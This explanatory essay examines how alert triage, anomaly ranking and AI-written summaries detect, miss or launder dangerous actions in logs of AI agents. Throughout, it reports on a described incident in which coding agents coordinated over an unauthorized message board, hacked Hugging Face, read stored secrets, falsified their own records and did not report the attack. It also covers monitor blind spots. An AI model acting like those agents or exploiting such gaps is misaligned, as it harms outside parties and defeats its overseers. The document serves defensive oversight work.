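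When many agents contribute to a harm, there may be no decisive event. Suppose agents upload a private file in 300 pieces and an outsider needs any 200 of them to rebuild it. If one upload were removed, the outsider could still rebuild the file. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each upload a responsibility of 1/101, because 100 others would have to be missing before that one mattered. Each upload's Shapley value is 1/300. A summarizer that ranked events individually could reasonably omit all 300 uploads.

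If the summarizer treats the 300 uploads as one event, that event easily passes the but-for test. But the summarizer has to group the uploads before applying the test, and the test doesn't show which actions to group. Looking for something the agents had in common may work better. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping any one of them would probably have made little difference, but they could hardly have organized the attack without the message board.

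## Sorting alerts for human attention

Causal methods need a known harm to start from. On an ordinary day there isn't one, but someone still has to decide which of a million recorded events to review. Most organizations use software to make the first selection by raising automatic warnings, or alerts. Alert triage means deciding which alerts a person reviews, and in what order. Security teams did this long before AI agents existed, so there is good evidence about how it goes wrong.

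### From log entries to a queue

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. It usually works from a SIEM, short for security information and event management system. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe the SIEM as the place where logs, warnings from other security tools and background facts about the network come together. For the software release, a SIEM would work roughly like this:

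1. It collects records from the four agents and the servers they use, and converts them to one format.
2. It adds context, such as which addresses are public.
3. It applies rules. One might raise an alert when an agent opens a credentials file (event 212), and another when an agent sends anything to a public address (event 1,871).
4. It groups alerts that share an agent, a machine or a short stretch of time into one case.
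5. It ranks the cases, for example by how severe the rule's author considered the danger.
6. It passes the top cases to an analyst, who closes each one or escalates it for a deeper look.

Event 640, where an agent copied the token into the notes, triggers no alert here because agents write to the notes all day. An analyst could write a rule that links a credentials file to a later public upload, but only after imagining this kind of leak.

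Grouping similar alerts saves reviewers a great deal of reading. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the US. In one incident, an attacker took over a database server and used it to probe other machines, which set off 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them of the same kind. When grouped by kind and source, the alerts fit on seven lines.

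### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue happens when people get so many warnings that they stop responding to them properly. Of the 20 practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The team also interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers, one of whom said that 99% of alerts were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them".

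That figure is one person's estimate. Most of these alerts were *benign triggers*, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. One SOC had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale raised an alert. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

Yang and colleagues studied a supercomputing center where a security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, 49% had benign triggers, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The center runs an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. AI agents will probably set off many benign alerts too, because much of their normal work consists of things intruders also do, such as running commands,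 reading credentials and uploading files.

### A million events a day, ten of them dangerous

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a company's agents generate a million events a day and ten are dangerous. A detector with 99% recall catches nearly all ten. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events, that adds about 10,000 alerts:

precision = 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

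Axelsson (1999) made this argument about detecting computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. In the example, perfect recall would catch one more dangerous event every ten days, while a false-alarm rate ten times lower would remove 9,000 alerts every day.

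The last column of the table allows 20 minutes to check each alert, the same figure that *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses in its estimates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision | Hours of checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,337 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 337 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 37 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 7 |

Judging whole runs instead of single events would also help. At 2,000 events per run, the size of the software release, a million events make up 500 runs. If the ten dangerous events fall in four of those runs, a detector with the same two error rates, applied once per run, would raise about nine alarms a day, four of them real. But a 1% false-alarm rate is much harder to reach for a whole run, because the detector could mistake any of 2,000 harmless events for an attack.

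### Ranking by the rarity of a whole chain

When people can check only some of the alerts, the order matters. Hassan and colleagues built NoDoze to rank alerts by how unusual the surrounding events are. In their main example, two alerts look the same because in each, a program makes an unusual connection to another machine. One program is malware that an employee downloaded by mistake, and it then encrypts files across the network. The other is a diagnostic tool that technical support ran. The difference shows in a provenance graph, where almost every step around the malware's connection is rare in that company and almost every step around the diagnostic tool's connection is common.

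NoDoze takes each chain of events that passes through the alert and calculates, for every event in it:

share = times this program did exactly this ÷ times it did this kind of thing to any target

Multiplying the shares gives the chain's regularity, and the anomaly score is 1 minus the regularity. (The full formula also weights the program or file at each end of an event, and corrects for length, because a longer product is smaller.)

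Applied to the release, the method might compare two uploads to the same public address, using invented shares:

| Step | Routine upload | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a file | Test results, 0.5 | Credentials, 0.02 |
| It writes to a shared file | Test log, 0.5 | Notes, 0.5 |
| The publisher packs that file | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The publisher uploads the bundle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Regularity | 0.0125 | 0.0001 |

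The upload is equally common in both columns, but the leak's chain is 125 times rarer, so its alert goes to the top.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze for five days on 191 machines at a company's research laboratory. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from attacks the team had staged and 314 were false. With a cutoff low enough to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. About half of the remaining alerts were real, up from one in seven. This result somewhat overstates NoDoze's performance, because the team chose the cutoff knowing which alerts were real, and because far fewer than one in seven alerts are real in practice. NoDoze is also limited by its speed. Together with the software that built its graphs, it handled 95% of alerts within 200 seconds each. In *Carbon Filter* (2024), Oliver, Batta and colleagues, some of them employees of the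 security vendor Broadcom, argue that even a minute per alert is too slow for customers who face tens of millions of alerts a day.

Rarity also stops being a useful warning sign when many agents do the same bad thing. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one outside connection a day, and the database covers the last ten days. The first agent to contact a forbidden site accounts for 0.01% of the connections. If 700 agents then contact the site every day for three days, the share rises to 21%, and the software treats the connection as normal. NoDoze counts an event at most once per machine per day so that one machine can't flood the database, but this limit doesn't help when the agents run on hundreds of machines.

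The Hugging Face investigators' measure of influence has the opposite weakness, since it ranks a method that spreads above a harmful act that nobody copies. A reviewer could use both measures. Operators can also compare new behavior with a fixed period before the agents started, or treat a sudden rise in the number of agents doing something new as a warning. The fixed period must not include any of the behavior operators want to detect. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first posted a message in the company's package store on May 12, two months before the attack, so using June's logs as the baseline would have made some of this traffic look ordinary.

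### Alerts that never fire

A dangerous event may not get a proper response because no alert fires, software hides the alert, or a person misjudges it. Ranking can't help with an event that never raised an alert. Hassan and colleagues assume that the detector catches every attack, that each attack includes at least one rare event, and that no attacker imitates normal behavior. Yang and colleagues found that 4 of 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing center could not be detected from its network alerts, although other tools could have caught them.

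Triage scores usually leave out attacks that raised no alert, because testers start from a list of alerts. If the rules catch 7 attacks in 11 and triage forwards 97% of those, the SOC responds to only 62% of all attacks.

Some harmful actions by AI agents resemble no known attack. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. About two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. A rule designed to catch break-ins probably wouldn't fire when an agent fills in a public web form. The tip was marked as spam, which is sensible for a false tip but gives nobody a reason to ask who sent it.

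### Alerts that software hides

Analysts regularly adjust their rules to reduce noise. A suppression rule, for example, makes the SIEM ignore a kind of alert from a particular source. A company that tests its agents' hacking skills could reasonably suppress hacking alerts from the test machines, but it would then also miss the alert if an agent started to attack something outside the test.

Grouping alerts into cases can hide a serious alert even when none are deleted. If the SIEM labels a case by its most common alert, a single report of a stolen password could go unnoticed among a thousand failed logins. Ranking each case by its most serious alert avoids this, and showing how many agents were involved helps a reviewer notice behavior that has spread.

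People can also check a random sample of the alerts that the software hides. Suppose it hides 10,000 alerts a day and a person reads 100 of them. If 300 of the hidden alerts come from the same harmful behavior, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one hidden alert is dangerous, the chance of including it is 1%. Sampling therefore works best for widespread behavior, which rarity scores are worst at catching.

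### Alerts that people misjudge

The best-known case is the theft of 40 million card records from the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new tool detected the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Many SOCs do the same because they don't trust a tool that often raises false alarms to act alone.

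Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) six cases from their own workplace, with about five minutes for each. The analysts classified 60 of 72 correctly but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. Three of the 12 misclassified a real alert about a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Many complained that information was missing, though nearly all of it was available in the logs or the company's database of machines. One explanation was "action was prevented, it is OK", which overlooks what a blocked attempt reveals about whoever made it. The study is small, but it used real alerts and the analysts' normal tools.

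OpenAI received two of the warnings below before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and two afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| July 4–6 | Outage of the package store, then an alert | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and fixed some weaknesses. |
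| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19 | Alert about unusual account activity | Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

Tests of hacking skills resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

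The report doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but a port sweep is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, a scheduled security scan looked like an attack, and all 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm. The responders on June 27 had also found that agents were leaving one another messages, which was much more important. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. A case note reading "port sweep, part of a hacking test" would have been accurate and would have supported the decision to carry on, while one reading "agents in separate tests are exchanging messages" might not have supported it.

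A correct decision can also come late. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their isolated environment.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. For the most severe alerts, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the default was to let the run continue. Pausing by default is practical only if severe alerts are rarely false. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but a test on a known incident doesn't show how often false alerts would interrupt harmless work.

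### AI models as triage analysts

Many SOC tools now include AI models, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) notes that little documentation exists of how commercial assistants work beyond marketing materials. In independent tests, accuracy scores depend heavily on the mix of alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. On a second set of 35 alerts, which included only five attacks, it was 97% accurate, but its one mistake was missing an attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced human analysts detect 85 to 90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70 to 80% of false alarms.

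The most detailed study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026), replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time. For each alert, the agent searched the logs for evidence, then closed or escalated it. With each of five common ways of organizing their reasoning, the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

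Many of the misses occurred because the agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety and were poor at checking their own decisions. When their searches returned no records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This would be especially dangerous with traces of AI agents, where a search can come back empty because the software never logged a tool's arguments or because a transcript ended early. When the agents reviewed their own decisions, one method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

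Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system of four agents. The first plans the search and commits to a decision, the second runs the searches, the third challenges the decision without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and the fourth judges between the first and third. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because people may never look at a closed alert again. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

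The test was narrow, however. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed requests to a web server, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A one-line program that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed only 2.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. An operator couldn't have known beforehand that this would work, but it means the study mostly measured whether the agents could recognize one kind of probing. Only two alerts involved an attacker gaining extra privileges, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did.

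Attacks were also much more common in the sample than they usually are. The four-agent system's scores imply about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, about one escalated alert in 120 would be real. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried instead that analysts would rely too heavily on the models.

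## Summaries written by AI models

A language model can read a long stretch of a trace and describe what happened, whereas an alert rule usually checks one event at a time and can catch only what its author thought to describe. No model can read a very large trace at once, so designers often use hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes small pieces of the trace and then summarizes the summaries.

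### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

In October 2024, Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer, so users could have Claude click buttons and fill in forms on real websites. The company expected some misuse, such as spam and fraud, but knew it could not predict every kind. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the monitor they had built for this feature. It has three steps:

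1. A model reads one interaction, meaning everything in the prompt and Claude's full reply. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. Software collects hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and a model summarizes them together. The result, called a usage summary, lists the kinds of activity, discusses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
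3. The model assigns a harm tier, using written definitions and examples. The tier helps determine which reports people review, and reviewers can open the cited interactions to check them.

If the first step reduces a 200,000-token interaction to a 400-token summary, the summary is 1/500 as long as the original. A model that can read 200,000 tokens at once can then read 500 such summaries together.

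The more common tool is a classifier, a model that scores how harmful each interaction looks. A request to click a button on a website looks harmless, because the user may be testing the site. A click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, may send thousands of such requests. Each request gets a low score, so the average is low too. A model that reads summaries of 500 such requests together can detect that they all involve clicks on the same advertisement.

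This works only if the related interactions are in the same group. If a click farm spread its requests over 500 accounts, a monitor that groups by user would put one harmless-looking line in each of 500 reports.

The monitor's instructions cover a list of specific harms and anything else overtly harmful. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't explicitly on the list. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms might have missed them. Most capable models would classify such a purchase as dangerous, but copying a token into shared notes, as in the software release, is much less obviously harmful.

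### What the 96% and 98% measure

To test the first step, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions. Some interactions came from real users and others from colleagues attempting misuse. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate, with nothing invented, and complete, with nothing important missing. They could answer "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", where "Mostly" allowed minor faults and "Partially" meant major ones.

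If "Yes" and "Mostly" both count as passes, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The summaries were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which is now two years old, so current models may well do better.

At a 2% failure rate, 100,000 interactions would produce 2,000 summaries with a serious gap. By another measure of the same summaries, the rate is 4%, which would mean 4,000 with serious errors. Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions the summaries missed.

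Suppose 50 of the 100,000 interactions contain a dangerous action. If omissions are random, the summaries miss about one of the 50. If the summarizer missed all 50, perhaps because dangerous actions are unusual and easy to misread, those would be only 50 of the 2,000 failures. A completeness score of 98% is therefore compatible with the summaries including any share of the dangerous actions, from none to all. The raters' sample included attempted misuse, but Sumers and colleagues don't report a separate score for it.

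Usage summaries are harder to check because they contain inferences about many interactions. Reviewers first read the usage summary. If they agreed that it pointed to misuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random selection of others. Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries highly reliable and used the reviewers' judgments to calculate precision and recall for the harm tiers.

The random selection is a good safeguard against misleading citations. But reviewers opened the originals only when the summary suggested a problem, so the procedure was much better at catching false alarms than omissions.

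The closest newer figures are Nagarajan and colleagues' scores for ledgers, given in "What a summary has to keep". They measure success at detecting broken rules, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than a general rating of completeness.

### Losses from one layer to the next

Anthropic's monitor summarizes in two layers, but a larger trace needs more. If every layer passes on a fraction p of the dangerous events that reach it, the share left after L layers is

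share left = p^L

| Kept by each layer | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

The Hugging Face transcripts come to 6.5 billion tokens by the earlier estimate. If a model summarizes each 200,000-token piece in 400 tokens, the first layer would produce 32,500 summaries, the second 65, and the third a single summary of about 300 words.

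The second layer probably performs worse than the first. The 98% figure comes from the first layer, where the model had only one interaction to describe. In the second layer, the model must fit 500 summaries into 400 tokens, less than one token each, so it has to leave most of them out.

The losses are greater when the danger lies in a combination of events. In the release, the final summary has to include both the copied token (event 640) and the public upload (event 1,871). If each event has an independent 90% chance of being kept at each of two layers, both reach the final summary 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Repeated behavior is much easier to keep. If ten agents separately attack a website and each first-layer summary has only a 50% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%.

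The simplest protection is to let serious findings skip layers of summarization. Anthropic's method can assign a harm tier to a single interaction as well as to a user's overall activity, so a system could send the worst interactions straight to a reviewer. A dangerous event could then be dropped at only one layer instead of three. Citations let a reviewer find the original text, but they help little if an earlier layer dropped the event.

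### What other designs keep

Anthropic also uses a system called Clio to find patterns across many users. According to besthub.dev's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Monitor Frontier AI Agent Behavior*, Claude extracts features such as the topic and language of each conversation. Software groups similar conversations, Claude names and summarizes each group, and the groups are merged into a hierarchy. The output is useful for learning what people do with a model and how often, but the summary of a large, ordinary group could easily leave out a single dangerous conversation.

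An OpenAI guide for developers applies similar grouping to multi-agent systems. Its example has 992 simulated runs in which agents, including specialists in areas such as pricing, supply and compliance, process orders for electric cars. Software turns each run into a short document that records the type of case, the agents involved, the handoffs between them, any problems found and the outcome. It then groups similar documents and labels each group with its most distinctive words. According to the guide, the grouping can find only what these documents include, and developers should spend more effort on the documents than on the grouping software's settings.

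OpenAI's method looks for recurring faults, so it handles rare dangers poorly. It groups only runs that already have a warning sign, such as a failed check or a request for human review. In the example, a group normally needs at least 24 runs, and the ranking omits runs that fit no group. The ranking combines how common a pattern is with how severe it is, but severity is scored only from 1 to 3, so a group of 100 mild cases can rank above a group of 24 of the most severe cases.

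For a high-ranking group, the software works backward from a visible problem and scores earlier events as possible causes. Closeness to the problem makes up 40% of the score, which would lower the score of an early step such as event 640. OpenAI presents the scores as a guide to where to look first, not as proof of cause.

Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, turns a user's rough description of a behavior into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains that behavior (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). A written rubric helps because people often disagree about what a word such as "sycophancy" covers, and experts can correct the rubric. A model applies it to each transcript separately, and another step then groups the results, for example by root cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). Transluce's *Search and clustering*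 recommends that users who don't know exactly what they want start with a broad rubric such as "cases of cheating" and refine it after seeing the first results.

The Hugging Face investigators' twelve sweeps worked similarly. An expert reading a detailed rubric beforehand might have noticed that their search for deception covered humans but not software. But a rubric applied to one transcript at a time can still miss a danger involving several agents. For example, the publisher's transcript might not show that the notes contained a token, so a search for leaked secrets could fail to flag it.

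In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used summaries with four fixed fields: the task's goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. They instructed the summarizing model to describe observable actions and edits without guessing whether the work was correct or what the agent had been thinking. The summaries helped them estimate coding agents' scores on a long test from a small part of it.

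They also measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. When two agents worked on the same task, the average distance between their summaries was only 0.005 greater if their outcomes differed. For the code they submitted, it was 0.033 greater. So the summaries described different approaches well but hardly separated success from failure. Software that groups runs by the overall similarity of such summaries might put a harmful run among harmless ones that took the same approach.

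The table estimates what each design would keep from the release.

| Design | What it mainly keeps | What it would probably keep of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Purpose and outcome of each interaction, with citations | The upload, and the token if the model thought it important |
| Clio | Themes and how common they are | One more run in a group such as "publishing software" |
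| OpenAI | Route, handoffs, outcome and problems found | Nothing, if the run passed its checks |
| Docent | Passages that match a rubric | The copied token, if the rubric covers secrets in shared files |
| Duan and colleagues | Goal, context explored, edits and path | The credentials file and the edit to the notes, perhaps without the token |

### Fixed fields or free text

A summarizer writing free text can easily leave out a topic without anyone noticing. A form makes it address each topic, and makes runs easier to compare. Duan and colleagues' fields suit a coding test, but the goal mostly repeats the task description, and no field asks what left the company. A form designed for safety might look like this for the release:

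| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensitive files opened | Credentials file, by the coder (212) |
| Secrets copied, and where | Access token into the shared notes, by the coder (640) |
| Data sent outside the company | Diagnostic bundle including the notes, to a public address, by the publisher (1,871) |
| Files deleted | None in the log, which covers all deletions |
| Attempts blocked | Unknown, as the log does not record them |
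| Anything else unusual | None noticed |

The entries for deletions and blocked attempts mean very different things, and a form that allowed only "none" would hide the difference. The last field is for dangers that the form's author did not foresee. Without it, this form would have no place to report that agents in separate tests were messaging one another.

Whoever writes the instructions also has to decide how much the model may infer. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to describe only what is visible on a phone's screen and the direct effect of the action, without guessing. This makes invented explanations less likely, but it also keeps the model from pointing out why an action matters.

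Like the ledgers, *EVIDENT* (2026) separates recording from judging. A model first lists the evidence visible in an agent's screenshots without deciding whether the agent succeeded, then compares that list with the agent's answer. For a safety summary, the judging step could also use a list of the company's public addresses. The separate judging step requires an extra call to the model and still depends on what the first step recorded.

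### One pass or several

A model that reads the whole record in one pass can connect an early event with a late one, but it may also overlook things. *Classifier context rot* tested whether models noticed dangerous actions by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the original transcripts. Repeating the instructions at intervals throughout the transcript helped only partly. The models were classifying transcripts, not summarizing them, but a summarizer also has to notice an action before it can report it.

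By comparison, two layers that each keep 98% lose about 4%. Smaller pieces therefore seem better for dangers that fit inside one piece. If the summarizer splits the release into pieces of 500 events, the token is copied in the second piece and the upload happens in the fourth. Overlapping the pieces would help only with events near a boundary. The two events can be connected only if the second summary records that the notes contain a token and the fourth records that the bundle contains the notes.

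Some systems summarize much smaller pieces of a trace. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) has a model describe the difference between the screenshots before and after an action. Such descriptions can be precise, but a run with 2,000 actions produces 2,000 of them, and a reviewer or another program still has to find the important ones.

Another option is to filter the record before a model reads any of it. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. A filter works well when the danger leaves a known sign, but it would be a poor way to discover a new kind of misbehavior, because no model reads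 the transcripts it doesn't flag.

### By agent, by time or by task

Grouping actions by agent is easiest because the log usually comes as one transcript per agent. It makes habits easier to notice, such as an agent repeatedly testing the limits of its permissions. But it separates actions by different agents that make sense only together, as when agent B deleted the invoices using agent A's old list.

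Grouping by time would have shown that mistake clearly, because all eleven events happened within 54 seconds. It helps little with the release, where the important events are far apart. In a busy system, a short period may also contain hundreds of unrelated activities.

Grouping by task gives a manager a readable account of each piece of work. But in the release, the coder copied the token while fixing tests and the publisher uploaded it while publishing, so the two steps of the leak would probably appear in different summaries. Agents may also be working on something other than their assigned tasks. In the Hugging Face case, summarizing each ExploitGym task separately would have split the agents' joint projects across hundreds of reports.

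Grouping by shared file works best for the leak. A summary of everything that happened to the notes would include the copied token, the tester's reading of it and the upload. A provenance graph can supply these groups, although a file that every agent uses all day will have a very long history.

Operators can use more than one grouping. The 100-agent run in the first section has 100 million tokens. Splitting it into pieces of 200,000 tokens produces 500 first-layer summaries, which total 200,000 tokens. Rereading those summaries in a different grouping takes only 0.2% as many tokens as reading the original run, so an operator could group them in all four ways. But the first-layer summaries have to include the agent, time, task and file names, because later layers can't group by missing details.

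### With or without the agents' reasoning

An agent's written reasoning often explains an otherwise puzzling action, but it can also be wrong or misleading. To address this, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, gave their summarizer the actions, reasoning and screenshots of an agent operating a desktop computer, and told it to treat the screenshots as the truth. If the agent wrote that it had clicked a button, the summarizer had to check whether the screen had changed accordingly. The summarizer then wrote a step-by-step account, a list of the main actions, a description of the final state and a short overview.

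This makes the summary less likely to repeat a false claim. However, where the agent's account and the screen disagree, the prompt tells the model to describe what it sees on the screen, so the summary may leave out the false claim. A safety reviewer would want to know both what the agent claimed and what the screen showed. A second model then looked for harmful behavior using only the summary, which it was instructed to trust. That made the analysis cheaper, but the second model could not find an action that the first had left out.

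*EVIDENT* is stricter and accepts an agent's thoughts as evidence only if the same information appears on the screen. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reverses the order used by Jones and colleagues. It relies first on the record of messages and actions, and uses screenshots as supporting evidence, because a tool's output can prove a result that no screenshot shows.

The better order depends on the system. Screenshots would help little with the release, where agents copy text and upload files without opening a window. The action log would be unreliable for the Hugging Face transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded commands. The summary should rely most on a record that captures the action and that the agent could not change.

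An agent's actions are harder to summarize without its written reasoning. Jones and colleagues normally used a small model, GPT-5 nano, to write summaries. But one of the agents they studied, OpenAI's Operator, produced no written reasoning, and early tests suggested that interpreting its behavior from actions and screenshots alone required a more capable model, so they used GPT-5.4 mini for that agent.

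A summary can include an agent's reasoning without presenting it as fact if it labels each statement with its source. For the release, it could read, "The publisher posted the notes at a public address (log, 1,871). It wrote that outside developers needed them to fix bugs (agent's reasoning)." The reviewer can then act on the upload immediately and question the explanation later.

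## How a summary omits a dangerous action or makes it look harmless

A summary could repeat the publisher's claim that outside developers needed the files without labeling it as the publisher's. The reviewer would then read about the leak without noticing anything wrong. This is laundering, in which the summary includes a dangerous event but makes it look harmless. An omission is an event in the trace that the summary leaves out. An invention is a statement in the summary that nothing in the trace supports.

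A reviewer can find invented statements in a summary by looking for each statement's source in the trace. This check misses omitted actions because the summary contains no statement about them. It can also miss a statement that makes a dangerous action look harmless, because every word of the statement may be true.

Most details that a summarizer invents only waste the reviewer's time, but a reassuring one, such as "the publisher removed all secrets before uploading", can be dangerous. When Wijk and colleagues searched the Hugging Face transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, their classifier returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. A summary that reported all ten would have overstated how often agents considered this by a factor of roughly two or three, making them look more conscientious than they were.

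Laundering also makes it harder to score a summary. Suppose a trace contains 20 dangerous events, and the summary describes 12 of them plainly, makes five sound harmless and omits three. Recall is 85% if any mention counts, but 60% if the description has to let the reviewer recognize the danger.

### Five ways to lose one leak

In the software release, the coder copied an access token into the shared notes (event 640), and the publisher posted the notes at a public address (event 1,871). Each of these one-line summaries hides part of that:

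| Form | Summary of the release | What the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped as rare | "Tests fixed and release published." | The upload |
| Buried in a total | "The agents changed 310 files and made 12 uploads." | Which upload was public, and what it contained |
| Detached from its cause | "The publisher posted diagnostics and the team's notes." | The token in the notes |
| Credited to the wrong agent | "The publisher put a token in the notes and posted them." | The coder's part |
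| In the acting agent's own words | "The publisher gave outside developers the files they needed to fix bugs." | Everything that made the upload dangerous |

Dropping an event and including it only in a total are both omissions, and the other three forms are laundering. Totals are a borderline case because the count of 12 uploads includes the leak, but no reviewer could identify it from the total.

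The summary that blames the publisher does the least damage, because the reviewer would still cancel the token. But the coder would start its next job without anyone knowing that it copies secrets into shared files. Agents themselves are sometimes wrong about who started something. PHASEONE10841 started the message board, but when it saw others posting there, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently didn't realize that it had inspired them. A summary based on its reasoning would describe a coincidence and fail to identify the agent that opened the unauthorized channel.

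A summary can just as easily leave out what may have caused an event. On the evening of July 9, one agent warned the others to stop an experiment in tampering with their own records, because the agents trying it had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment had shut them down, but a summary that listed only "seven runs ended" would give a reviewer no reason to check whether it had.

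A summary that repeats an agent's reasoning can make the agent's choice look like something it couldn't avoid. Some agents that thought about reporting the attack reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone outside, but Wijk and colleagues point out that these agents never tried to find one. The summary "The agents had no way to report the attack" would be a fair account of the agents' reasoning, but it would leave out that they never tried.

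### Measured omissions and overgeneralizations

Omissions are hard to count because somebody has to know what is missing. The investigators' sweep for tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, but they came across several more it had missed, including PHASEONE10841's. They think the classifier had trouble because the falsification was often complex and ran in the background, and they expect the true total to be somewhat higher.

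The definition used in a search can affect the result more than the model's mistakes do. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A reviewer who sees only the 20% figure can't tell how much it depends on the definition.

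A summarizer overgeneralizes when it drops the conditions on a finding. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined the attack. Reporting that figure without the four-hour condition would overstate participation, because only about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board at any time (58%) took part.

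Small samples can lead to the same mistake. To save time, the investigators ran some searches on only 10 to 30 of the 285 transcripts they had in early August. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. If 30 randomly chosen transcripts contain no example, up to about 10% of the full set could still contain one, at 95% confidence. With 10 transcripts, the limit is 26%. Shortening this finding to "No agent thought the attack was part of its task" would claim far more than the search could show.

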